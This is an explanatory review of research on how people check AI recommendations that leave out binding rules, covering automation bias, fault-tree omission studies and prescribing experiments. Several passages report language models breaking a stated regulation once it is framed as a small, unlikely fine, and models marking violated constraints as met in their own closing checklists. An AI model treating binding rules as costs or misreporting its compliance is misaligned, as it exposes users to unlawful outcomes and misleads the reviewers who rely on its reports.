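# How people review AI recommendations that leave out rules they must still follow

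## The task of checking a recommendation against a rule it does not mention

In many organisations, software now proposes decisions and a person approves them. A doctor may sign a prescription that a computer suggested, or a lawyer may file a brief that a language model drafted. That person is responsible for the result, but the software's output may not mention some of the rules that apply to it. The patient may have a condition that rules out the drug, or the client may have set a written requirement that the draft does not reflect. Research on how people handle these omissions is spread across medicine, law, hiring, aviation and AI agents, and researchers use the same few terms for different things.

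### An invented example

In this invented case, a purchasing tool recommends that a shop order 100 units of a solvent and lists the price, expected demand and shelf life. The shop's licence allows it to keep at most 60 units in stock, but the tool's output does not mention the licence. The shop has none in stock. The manager has read the licence, and the order goes out only if she approves it.

The proposed order is a *recommendation*, which here means any output of a decision aid that proposes an action, a plan, a draft or a score for a person to approve. The manager is the *reviewer*, who must accept, change or reject the recommendation and is responsible for the outcome. The cap of 60 is a *binding rule*, a constraint that the final decision must satisfy regardless of the recommendation. It is also an *unlisted rule* because it applies to this order but does not appear in the output.

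The manager can trade price, demand and shelf life against one another, so a low enough price may make up for a short shelf life. But no discount makes it lawful to stock more than 60 units, because that limit is a binding rule. If q is the size of the order and s is the stock already on the shelf, the tool searched for the q with the highest expected profit, while the manager has to find the best q for which s + q ≤ 60.

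People and AI models both confuse rules with costs, especially when breaking the rule carries a fine. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants under a regulation that required them to use certified vendors, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt stated the requirement without mentioning a fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When it added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, one of those ten, Gemini 3 Flash, complied only 34% of the time. The regulation was the same in both conditions, but the model had begun to treat it as a cost.

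A recommendation can comply with a rule it does not mention. If the tool had recommended 50 units, the order would have been lawful, even though the output still would not have mentioned the licence. If 20 units had already been on the shelf, the same order would have broken the cap. The manager therefore cannot infer a breach from the omission, or compliance from a modest-looking number. She has to check the order and the existing stock against the cap. Similarly, a study that counts how many outputs mention a rule does not measure how many break it.

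A recommendation that mentions a rule may still break it. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) examined language models that developed ideas over several turns of conversation under stated hard constraints. A judging model marked 282 of 4,658 constraint checks, about 6%, as stretched or violated. In a sample of 50 of those departures, the models marked none as unmet in their own closing checklists. A language model did most of that labelling, so the exact count calls for some caution, but the pattern suggests that reviewers still need to check the budget themselves when a checklist says "budget: met".

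### Omissions, omission errors and commission errors

"Omission" has two meanings in this literature. From here on, an *omission* is content missing from the output, such as the licence cap in the shop example. An *omission error* is a reviewer's failure to notice a problem that the aid did not point out. The manager who changes the order to 60 has dealt with an omission without making an omission error.

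A *commission error* occurs when a reviewer accepts something wrong in the aid's output. The manager would have made one by believing an output that wrongly stated that the licence allows 120 units. The original example is harder to classify because the recommendation to order 100 was itself wrong. The label depends on the source of the fault. Price, demand and shelf life were all correct, and the order fails only because of a cap that nothing in the output indicated, so approving it is an omission error.

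Studies of AI-written documents often apply "omission" and "commission" to the text instead of the reader. For example, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) calls a fact removed from a clinical note an omission and a fact added or altered a commission. Its numbers describe notes and are not rates of human error.

Automation bias explains how the aid leads to the reviewer's mistake. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In the shop, a manager with this bias who used to open the licence file before each solvent order would now read only the tool's figures.

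A missed cap is not enough to show automation bias, since the manager might have forgotten the licence without the tool too. Suppose 40 managers in 100 approve an unlawful order when they use the tool. If 38 in 100 place an unlawful order when they work out the quantity themselves, the tool has changed very little. If only 10 do, the tool accounts for most of the breaches. The rate at which people make the same error on the same cases without any aid is called the *unaided baseline*.

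*Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, a study of automated assistance in a dynamic detection task, also recommends using the performance of the automation alone as a benchmark. It notes that people working with an aid typically perform somewhere between the automation alone and people without the aid. The solvent tool on its own would break the cap every time, so a manager who catches the problem on half of her orders does better than the tool, but she may still do worse than she would have without it.

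Some errors people make with an AI aid have nothing to do with the aid. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal treatment of oversight law, cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament ruptures on MRI scans. It reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, so more than half had another source.

### Why the output leaves the rule out

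The simplest reason a recommendation leaves out a rule is that the tool never had it. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* describes a program that drafted replies to patients' messages with access to some chart information, such as medications, but not to clinic notes, so a draft could not have reflected a restriction that a doctor had recorded only in a clinic note. Length limits can have the same effect. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports that missing information was the main weakness of AI chart summaries, and suggests that a small context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) may have kept the model from reading some of the notes it needed.

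Giving the model the rule helps a great deal, at least when the rule is a number. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) asked a language model, gpt-5.6-luna, to recommend housing under limits on budget, bedrooms and commute. Of the 120 listings, 80 broke exactly one limit, so a random choice would break a limit about two times in three. With direct prompting, the model's recommendations broke one 1.8% of the time, nearly always the commute limit. These limits were simple, and each listing included the relevant figures. A contraindication buried in a patient's history is harder to apply. Still, the result suggests that for rules like the solvent cap, the first question is whether anyone entered the rule.

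Models sometimes break a rule they have been given without mentioning it. Okamoto and colleagues examined more than 6,000 violations by the purchasing assistants and found that the assistants cited the regulation in their stated reasoning in 96% of them and never mentioned it in the rest. The share of violations with no mention of the regulation ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% across models, and the two models with the highest shares were among the four most compliant overall. A reviewer who reads the reasoning would therefore see the rule in most of these cases, unlike one who sees only the name of the chosen vendor.

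A rule may also lie outside the tool's purpose. The solvent tool is meant to match orders to sales, and another department may well handle licensing. Official approval of a tool can make this easy to miss. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' AI rules, Williams (2026) points out that approval by the courts' technology division means a product is technologically safe to use, but not that it suits any particular task.

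Summarising also loses rules. The best-documented case is AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Fox and colleagues report that omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in three published human audits. *One note in three* (2026), a census of three commercial scribes, found a far lower share, with added and wrong content making up 62.8% of its 618 verified findings. Much of the gap comes from differences in counting. In the census, a panel checked every suspected error and confirmed only 6.1% of suspected omissions, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications. Clinical notes are repetitive, so a fact missing under one heading often appears under another. The census found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in the one published audit that had used the same measure. The high percentages are best read as shares of the errors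 that auditors found. They do not measure how likely a note is to omit something, let alone a binding rule.

Finally, the person who wrote the template or prompt may have assumed that the reader already knows the rule. This can be reasonable. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that a concise note may legitimately leave out things that came up in the consultation. Similarly, people would soon stop reading a purchasing report that reprinted the whole licence every week. But the manager sees the same three figures whether somebody checked the cap and thought it too obvious to print or nobody ever entered it.

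### Why the rule still binds the reviewer

The licensing authority granted the licence to the shop. The terms of the licence stay the same even if a purchasing report leaves out the cap and the manager relies on that report.

Williams describes a New York model rule, available to judges since June 2026, that requires anyone who uses AI in a court filing to review it carefully, including people who represent themselves. Their signature certifies that they did the review, and they may be sanctioned if they did not. The rule's wording focuses on invented cases and statutes, which appear in the text of the filing. But a New York judge cited by Williams said that a major problem with AI-generated filings is that they ignore controlling decisions of the state's appellate courts. A controlling decision is a rule that binds the case even if the filing does not mention it.

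Williams concludes that when an output leaves something out, reviewing it cannot fulfil the duty, even in principle, because the reviewer can find the gap only by redoing the work. This is persuasive for a lawyer who does not know that the controlling case exists, but it seems too strong for the solvent manager. She knows the cap, so she can check the recommendation with one comparison, without making a new sales forecast. The work involved in checking depends heavily on whether the reviewer already knows the rule, and most of the available studies are vague about this.

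Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while those systems are in use. Providers must supply each system in a form that lets its overseers understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on output automatically, in particular where a system provides recommendations for people to decide on. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

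Article 14 does not specifically address rules that the output leaves out. Its nearest provision covers the system's limitations, and a provider could reasonably read it as a reason to state which rules the system does not check. Licence caps and contraindications come from other law and bind the reviewer independently of the Article. An ordinary stock-ordering tool would probably not count as high-risk, but the manager would still have to respect the cap.

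Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The wording of Article 14 did not change. The European Commission marked no amendments to it in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, where it marks amended passages.

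### What researchers have tested

As of October 2026, searches of arXiv, a preprint server, and PubMed, an index of medical papers, found no experiment on the exact situation in the shop, though one may well exist elsewhere. Such an experiment would confirm that participants know a rule, give them a recommendation that breaks it without mentioning it, and count how many of their final decisions comply. Preferably, it would also include a comparison group that works without the tool.

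The study closest to this task is probably *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, in which 120 medical students prescribed for simulated patients with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. The condition without alerts provides an unaided baseline, but the study does not show whether a student who missed an error had forgotten the rule or had never learned it. Experiments on *private information*, meaning facts or rules that the person knows but the AI has no access to, avoid this problem, but they usually give people evidence to weigh rather than a limit to obey.

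Other studies look at experts. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025), specialists assessed AI drafts of regulatory documents and found them unfit to submit because of gaps such as missing dose regimens and control-group results. Those specialists were assessing completeness, which makes gaps easier to spot than routine approval does. Fox and colleagues cite a planted-error study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as they caught objective errors. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, intensive care doctors examined six simulated patients with sepsis and prescribed for them with AI recommendations, some of which were unsafe.

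| Near case | What the output leaves out | Does the reviewer know it? | What the study measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* | An alert about a prescribing error | Uncertain; the participants are medical students in their last two years | Errors missed with correct, incorrect and no alerts |
| Private information experiments | A fact the AI cannot see | Yes | Quality of the final judgement |
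| *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* | Content that a submission must contain | Yes, as experts | Gaps found during a quality assessment |
| Planted-error study cited by Fox and colleagues | Clinical information | Unclear from the citation | Omissions caught, compared with objective errors caught |
| *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* | No particular rule; some recommendations are unsafe | Doctors examine the patient before they prescribe | Where doctors look and what they prescribe |
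| Okamoto and colleagues | The purchasing regulation, in about 4% of violations | No human reviewer; the model has the rule | Whether the model picks a certified vendor |

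## Why a missing rule is hard to notice

A careful reader can question a wrong price in a recommendation because it is on the page, but can't see a licence cap that was left out. It seems to follow that careful reading of the recommendation can never reveal a missing rule, and Williams draws that conclusion about legal documents drafted with AI. The argument would apply even to skilled, attentive reviewers, but it doesn't establish how hard the rule is to find elsewhere.

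### What reading the output can establish

The argument's first premise is that the output doesn't show when a rule has been left out. Suppose two shops with empty shelves and identical sales use the same purchasing tool. One has a licence for 60 units of solvent and the other for 200. The tool has neither licence on file, so it gives both managers the same page, which recommends ordering 100 units. That order would be unlawful for the first shop but lawful for the second.

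The second premise is that someone who reads only the output can question only what it shows. An outsider who knows nothing about either shop could ask whether the price is current or the demand forecast is too high. But because the two pages are identical, she has to give the same answer about whether each order is legal, however slowly she reads, and she will be wrong about one of them.

To find a missing rule, a reviewer needs a source other than the AI's output. She can remember the rule, look it up, or redo the analysis and see whether she gets a different answer.

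The first premise is not always true. If the tool prints a licence line whenever it has a licence on file, a regular user may notice when the line is missing. A page that mentions no licence is uninformative only if it would have looked the same with a licence on file, and she may not know whether her tool works that way.

Williams argues that a lawyer can check an invented citation, a misquoted source or a misstated holding in a legal draft against the legal databases. If the draft missed a controlling case, she would have nothing to look up and would have to redo the research. This is a conceptual argument that Williams did not test experimentally. If it is right, a lawyer will spend much of the time the tool saves on checking. A lawyer who does not have that time could turn down the task, write the document without the tool, or use the tool only for the parts she can check. She could also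 check what she can, accept the remaining risk and sign. Williams warns that some of these choices may leave her liable.

The premises show only that the reviewer needs some outside source. Redoing the work is the source that takes the most effort, and an easier one might be enough in at least three situations.

### Short lists, telling actions and experts

The set of rules may be short and closed. Williams discusses a legal task with a closed set, technology-assisted review, in which software searches a lawsuit's documents for the relevant ones. Because the collection is fixed, people can label a sample and estimate *recall*, the share of the relevant documents that the software found. US courts have accepted the method on that basis for over a decade. A generated brief has no such fixed collection, so nobody can say what share of the relevant law it contains without first working out what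 the relevant law is.

Many binding rules resemble the document collection more than the brief, because a reviewer can check them one by one. If the solvent licence has nine conditions, the manager can go through all nine in a few minutes, though she still needs a source outside the output to do it. It may be harder for her to know whether the licence contains every rule that applies. The shop's lease or insurance policy might set a lower limit on stored solvent.

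The proposed action may also bring the rule to mind. An order for 100 units might make the manager picture the storeroom, and then the licence on its wall. An order for 65 would also break the cap, but it looks much more like an ordinary week's order. Nobody appears to have measured how often a proposed action reminds a reviewer of a rule. Williams describes a loosely similar case, a benchmark in which Liu and colleagues planted errors in legal briefs to test citation-checking software. The software reliably caught cases that did not exist, but did not reliably catch wrong page references or misrepresented content. The parallel is loose because the errors were in the text and software was looking for them. Still, it seems reasonable to expect that people will catch wide breaches of a rule more often than narrow ones.

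Finally, an expert may know what should be there. The physicians in the planted-error study mentioned earlier caught omissions about as often as objective errors, which suggests that omissions aren't always invisible to readers. Using a second AI model to check for omissions is less promising, since language models also have trouble with missing content. Some of the best evidence on how much expertise helps people comes from garage mechanics.

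### Fault trees with missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people noticed missing branches in trees for a car that fails to start. The chapter *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) also describes the study's design and results.

One group of 93 college students saw a full tree of reasons a car might not start, with six named branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief. A seventh branch covered "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw pruned trees, with three of the named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they could see. If the students with pruned trees had allowed for the missing branches, they would have moved those branches'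 share into "all other problems".

Students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8% to "other". Students whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches should have assigned 46.8% to "other" to cover the missing branches, but they assigned only 14.0%. They gave most of the missing share to the branches still on the page, and the battery's share grew from 26.4% to 43.2%.

| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share with full adjustment | Part of the removed share that reached "other" |
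|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | About 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | About 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | About 41% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the deletions as lay people. The figures suggest the mechanics did slightly better than that. On the same pruned tree, they moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", while the students moved about 16%. The size of that gap is very uncertain because there were 16 mechanics in one group and 13 in the comparison group. But the mechanics clearly did not make up for the missing branches, even though they must have known that cars have ignition systems.

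*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports a later experiment with a similar result. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they too failed to adjust completely. Slovic and colleagues also replicated their original result in a second study, in which people who saw a pruned tree judged the car less likely overall to fail to start than people who saw the full tree did.

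The instructions told participants that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". A purchasing report that ended with "other requirements may apply" would give its reader about the same warning. If the result carries over, the reader would still allow too little for those requirements, and a report that listed fewer rules might make the order look safer. Nobody has tested this with recommendations. The participants estimated frequencies and did not have to approve anything. Overlooking a binding rule is also more serious than giving too little weight to ignition faults, which makes an estimate somewhat worse, because a manager who misses the cap places an unlawful order.

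Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that people overlook causes missing from a fault tree mainly because those causes don't come to mind easily, a problem known as availability. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belonged to made this worse. They also varied how credible the tree's cover story was, to test whether people trust whoever drew the tree and assume that a missing branch cannot matter much. Credibility explained none of the effect, although participants had definite ideas about what a credible tree looks like.

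If the same holds for recommendations, telling reviewers to trust the tool less would not be enough, because a manager who distrusts it would still have to think of the licence. This is an inference from diagrams of car faults, and people may well trust software differently.

In a second experiment reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who listed more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a lower share than people who listed fewer. Producing a long list felt difficult, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. In two further experiments, this difficulty influenced people who knew little about the subject, while more knowledgeable people relied on the reasons they had recalled. A new employee asked to name ten rules that the purchasing tool might have missed could therefore end up more reassured than one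 asked to name two. This is speculative, but it would be easy to test.

### When partial information seems like enough

Consumer researchers use the term *omission neglect* for a failure to notice or allow for missing important information. Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Herr (1992) studied how people judge products from incomplete descriptions in *The Role of Prior Knowledge and Missing Information in Multiattribute Evaluation*. People who knew little about the type of product tended to judge as though the description were complete. More knowledgeable people were more likely to notice that information was missing, and they made more moderate judgements. For the purchasing report, this suggests that a newly hired manager would consider only price, demand and shelf life, while an experienced one might wonder about storage. But while moderating a judgement is sensible when a product feature is missing,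 it doesn't ensure that a decision follows a missing rule. A manager who felt uneasy and cut the order from 100 units to 80 would still break the cap.

In a larger and more recent experiment, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked people directly whether they had enough information. For *The illusion of information adequacy*, they recruited 1,261 people in the United States online and had them read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another school or stay separate. The 252 people in the control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and only one side's three arguments.

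People who read only one side's arguments rated their information as adequate as the control group, which read both, rated theirs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.021 to 0.022), and a separate test confirmed that the groups were statistically equivalent. The groups also felt equally competent to decide. But 55% of the control group recommended a merger, compared with about 88% of those who had read only the arguments for it and about 23% of those who had read only the arguments against. People with half the information were also more confident in their recommendation, at 71 points out of 100 compared with 65 for the control group.

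When asked whether they still had questions about the school, these participants on average answered near the middle of the scale. They considered their information adequate despite their doubts, and many reviewers may feel the same way when they approve something.

Gehlbach and colleagues wrongly predicted that people who later read the other side's arguments would cling to their first recommendation. About two thirds did keep it, but after seeing the missing information, enough people switched that the groups recommended a merger about as often as the control group had. The researchers attribute this partly to the school being invented, so nobody had strong opinions about it beforehand. An earlier experiment of theirs gave similar results, but they call for studies on other issues, including ones people already have knowledge and beliefs about.

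The researchers also raise the obvious criticism that participants had no way of knowing three arguments had been withheld, so it is hardly surprising that they did not notice the gap. The study therefore fits best with a reviewer who has never learned the rule. It suggests, again by inference, that such a reviewer would rate a report without the licence cap as just as complete as one with it, and might approve the order with more confidence. The solvent manager is in a different position because she has read the licence, and her difficulty is remembering it.

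### How a partial list can interfere with memory

Research on *part-list cuing* suggests that seeing some of the rules can make it harder to remember the others. Slamecka (1968), in *An Examination of Trace Storage in Free Recall*, had people study lists of words, then showed some participants part of the list to help them recall the rest. They recalled fewer of the remaining words than participants who received no help. Many later experiments found the same thing. Nickerson (1984), in the review *Retrieval Inhibition from Part-Set Cuing*, called the effect a persisting enigma because no single explanation accounted for it. One proposal is that the words shown become stronger in memory and crowd out the others. Another is that they disrupt the order in which a person would otherwise recall the list.

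If this carries over to rules, a manager could be less likely to remember the fifth storage condition when a report prints the other four than when it prints none. That would be a problem for designers, since the natural first step towards fixing an omission is to add a few rules to the output. But remembering a licence is very different from remembering a word list. Participants in these experiments usually learned an arbitrary list minutes before being tested, while a manager may have worked under the same licence for years and know why each condition is there.

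Bäuml and Samenieh (2012), in *Influences of Part-List Cuing on Different Forms of Episodic Forgetting*, found that seeing part of a list can improve recall of the rest, instead of impairing it, when people have lost touch with the context in which they learned it. A partial list might therefore remind a manager of the missing cap if she last read the licence two years ago in another branch. It is not known which effect is stronger when someone is approving a recommendation, but the answer probably depends on how recently they used the rule.

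## Rules missed because the recommendation was silent

The solvent manager knows her licence, so she already has the outside source she needs, but she may not use it if the tool gives her reason to think the order has been checked. Many decision aids warn about some problems, and people who work with them come to treat a warning as a sign of trouble. They can then easily start to treat the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well.

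### When no warning looks like a passed check

When an aid checks a rule, the absence of a warning is often good evidence that the rule was followed. Suppose the purchasing tool compares orders with a list of rules, and 100 of every 1,000 orders break one of them. The tool warns about 90 of those 100 and, by mistake, about 45 of the other 900. Of the 865 orders without a warning, 10 break a rule. The manager should therefore lower her estimate of the chance of a breach from 10% to about 1.2% when she sees no warning.

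Now suppose that 100 of every 1,000 orders exceed the licence cap, and the cap is not on the tool's list. The tool never warns about it, so an order without a warning still has a 10% chance of exceeding the cap. In general, let p be the share of orders that break a rule, d the chance of a warning when they do, and f the chance of a false alarm when they don't. The chance of a breach when there is no warning is then

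p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

If the tool does not check a rule, d and f are both zero and the expression reduces to p. The manager would be wrong to apply the 1.2% to that rule, because the figure is still 10%, but an empty warning box looks the same whether or not the tool checks the rule.

On this account, the manager is wrong about what the tool covers. She might instead infer nothing about its coverage and stop opening the licence file because checking now feels like the tool's job. The result is the same unlawful order in both cases, but the remedies differ. A list of the rules the tool checks should help a manager who has misjudged its coverage, but may do little for one who has stopped checking. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* acknowledges that the causes of automation bias remain unsettled.

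She may also have missed the cap because it was hard to spot, with or without a tool. To separate difficulty from the tool's influence, an experiment has to compare reviews done with no aid, with an aid that warns about the problem, and with an aid that fails to warn. The experimenter also has to rotate the cases through these conditions at random, or the hardest cases might all fall in one.

Researchers first made this kind of comparison in aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some with a very reliable but imperfect aid and some without. The students without the aid did better on events that the aid failed to announce. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and found that readers using it were more likely to miss cancers it had not marked than readers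 working without it. Both studies tested whether people detected something, such as a gauge reading or a cancer, and not whether they remembered and applied a rule.

### The prescribing experiment

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) comes much closer. The researchers gave 120 medical students nine invented patients each. For each patient, the students read a short history and a list of three or eight medicines, then entered the prescriptions in a simulated system. One medicine on each list was unsafe for that patient because it was the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a duplicate, or dangerous in combination with another medicine. The researchers chose errors serious enough that a doctor should avoid the medicine in all circumstances, which makes them breaches of binding rules. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal,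 five as serious and three as significant.

For three of the patients, the students had no aid, and the researchers told them so. For another three, the system warned only about the unsafe medicine. For the last three, it gave no warning about the unsafe medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The researchers assigned patients to conditions at random. In every condition, the students could find the error by opening a standard drug reference from the prescribing screen.

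The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but had occasionally been wrong, and that students "should always double check with the inbuilt drug information reference". They did not say which kinds of error the system looked for, so a student who saw no warning could not know what had been checked.

| Condition | Unsafe medicine missed | Safe medicine wrongly withheld |
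|---|---|---|
| No aid | 49.1% (159 of 324) | 7.4% (24 of 324) |
| Aid that warned correctly | 8.3% (28 of 338) | 5.3% (18 of 338) |
| Aid that failed to warn and raised a false alarm | 77.8% (277 of 356) | 64.3% (229 of 356) |

The article describes the rise from 49.1% to 77.8% as "28.7% more" errors, but 28.7 is the difference in percentage points. In relative terms, students missed the error about 58% more often with the failing aid than with none. Because they missed about 49 errors in 100 even without an aid, difficulty alone could account for well over half of the misses with the failing aid. The failing aid cut the number of errors they caught by more than half, from about 51 in 100 to 22.

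The students probably missed so many errors without an aid because they were inexperienced. Just over half rated their knowledge of medicines as fair, and only seven of the 120 had any training in electronic prescribing. Experienced prescribers would presumably miss fewer errors unaided, but it is unclear from these data how much of that advantage they would lose when an aid failed to warn them.

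A correct aid helped a great deal. If the rates in the table held in general, an aid would reduce the total number of missed errors unless it failed to warn about more than roughly 59% of errors. Most alert systems presumably do better than that. But the calculation pools every kind of error, and a system gives no warnings about a rule it never checks. If nobody entered the solvent licence, the tool won't warn about any breach of the cap. The article cites earlier research in which more accurate automation made people more prone to miss its failures, so the tool's success with other rules may make people even more likely to miss these breaches.

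### What the prescribing experiment leaves open

Whenever the aid failed to warn about the unsafe medicine, it also flagged a safe one, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of a missing warning. The false alarm could have led students to miss more unsafe medicines in several ways. It showed them that the system was checking, which would make the lack of a warning on the other medicines more reassuring. It also took up time and attention. And since every list contained exactly one unsafe medicine, students may have come to expect one problem per patient and stopped looking once they had dealt with the flagged medicine.

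The false alarm may have led students to check the wrong medicine. In a third of the cases, the researchers planned to interrupt students with a dose calculation while they were looking at drug information. They excluded the cases in which the interruption never appeared: 36 of 120 with no aid, 22 with the correct aid and 4 with the failing aid. Those students most likely never opened the drug information. If so, nearly everyone with the failing aid looked something up, and most still missed the unsafe medicine. Each alert gave direct access to information about the medicine it named, so many of those students may have read about the safe medicine named in the false alarm. This is an inference from the exclusions, which the researchers did not analyse in this way.

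The exclusions made little difference, although they could also have distorted the baseline by removing students who may not have checked anything. Without any of the interrupted cases, students missed 47.1% of errors with no aid, 8.3% with the correct aid and 77.1% with the failing aid.

A cleaner design would add cases in which the aid raises no alerts. If students with the aid still missed far more errors in those cases than students without an aid, the false alarm could not be the explanation. The solvent tool is closer to this untested condition than to the one the researchers tested, because it prints its three figures and no warnings. The increase of 28.7 points may therefore not predict what the manager would do.

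With the failing aid, students prescribed the wrong drug 116 times, compared with 57 times unaided, and missed 60 dangerous combinations, compared with 28. The number of dose errors they missed rose less, from 55 to 72. The conditions differed slightly in size and the researchers did not test this pattern, so it may not be reliable. If it is real, unlisted rules may be especially easy to miss when using a failing aid. A student can often judge a dose from the prescription itself, but she can spot a wrong drug or a dangerous combination only by comparing the prescription with something else, as the manager must compare the order with her licence.

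Some of the recorded misses were probably deliberate. When the aid warned correctly, students still prescribed the unsafe medicine in 8.3% of cases, overriding the alert. Their common reasons were that the patient needed treatment for the condition or already took the medicine regularly. The scoring recorded what students prescribed, so in the other two experimental conditions it could not distinguish those who noticed the problem and went ahead from those who never noticed it.

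Longer cases and interruptions made no clear difference to how often students missed errors, but they could still matter in a busy clinic. Even without an aid, students missed about as many errors in the short cases as in the long ones, which suggests that the long cases were not much harder. After each interruption, the screen still showed students' half-finished orders, so it was easy to resume. The patients were also invented, so mistakes had no real consequences.

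### Less checking with an aid

If people treat the absence of a warning as a passed check, we would expect them to look things up less when they have an aid. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi tested this in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), another simulation with medical students. Students spent less time viewing drug references with decision support than without it. The US patient safety site AHRQ PSNet notes, in a summary under the same title, that they consulted references less even when the support was wrong. In those cases, less checking was associated with more prescribing errors.

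This fits the idea that the aid replaces the reviewer's own search, and the comparison with unaided students rules out the possibility that the students never checked. The link between checking and errors is weaker evidence because the students chose how much to check, and the more careful ones may have both looked up more and known more.

People may also look something up and then fail to use it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites earlier experiments in which some people accepted wrong advice after viewing all the information they needed to reject it. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". In the shop, a manager could open the licence, scroll past the storage limit and approve 100 units. Anyone reading a log of opened files might then think she had checked the order properly.

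Lyell and colleagues recommend making verification easier without adding to the workload or losing the benefit of correct alerts. How hard verification is depends on the rule. To clear eight medicines, a student must compare each with the patient's conditions and with the other seven, while the manager only has to compare one total with one limit. The prescribing results may therefore overstate how often people would skip a check as short as hers, though nobody appears to have tested a rule that simple.

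### Drafts and plans from language models

Although a drafted letter has no warning box that could be left empty, a reviewer might still take a fluent, complete-looking draft as a sign that it includes the important points.

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2025), the planted-error study that Fox and colleagues cite, tested doctors on drafts of this kind. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and could edit each one before "sending" it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors planted in four of the drafts. Two were in the text: a misspelt medicine name and outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two were mainly omissions. One reply did not identify urgent signs of a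 possible blood clot. Another gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child's symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors. On average, they missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only five dealt with the ketoacidosis error, and only one corrected all four errors. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

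Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft without correcting the error. Hospitals that count edits to check whether doctors review AI drafts would record those physicians as careful reviewers.

The two omissions resemble the solvent case. The patient's message listed the symptoms, so the physicians didn't have to rely on the draft alone, and most primary care doctors know that signs of ketoacidosis in a child require emergency care. If these physicians knew this, they had trouble applying a familiar rule while reading a plausible reply that suggested something else. But every physician worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis without one.

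Doctors may also rely on drafts less in real clinics than they did in the simulation. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises several trials in working health systems. Clinicians used 12% of the drafts in one trial and an average of 20% in another. In a third, they used 17.5% at first and 35.8% in a later follow-up, but only 2.6% with few or no edits. A clinician who ignores a draft doesn't send its errors, so the simulation probably overstates how often faulty replies reach patients.

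The low usage is only partly reassuring, since clinicians may keep only the drafts that look good, and a draft with a missing warning can easily look good. One study reviewed by Hu and colleagues used hypothetical messages from cancer patients and found that AI replies gave more education and less direct instruction to act than doctors' own replies. Both omissions in the planted-error study were roughly of this kind, since each reply should have told the patient to get urgent help but didn't.

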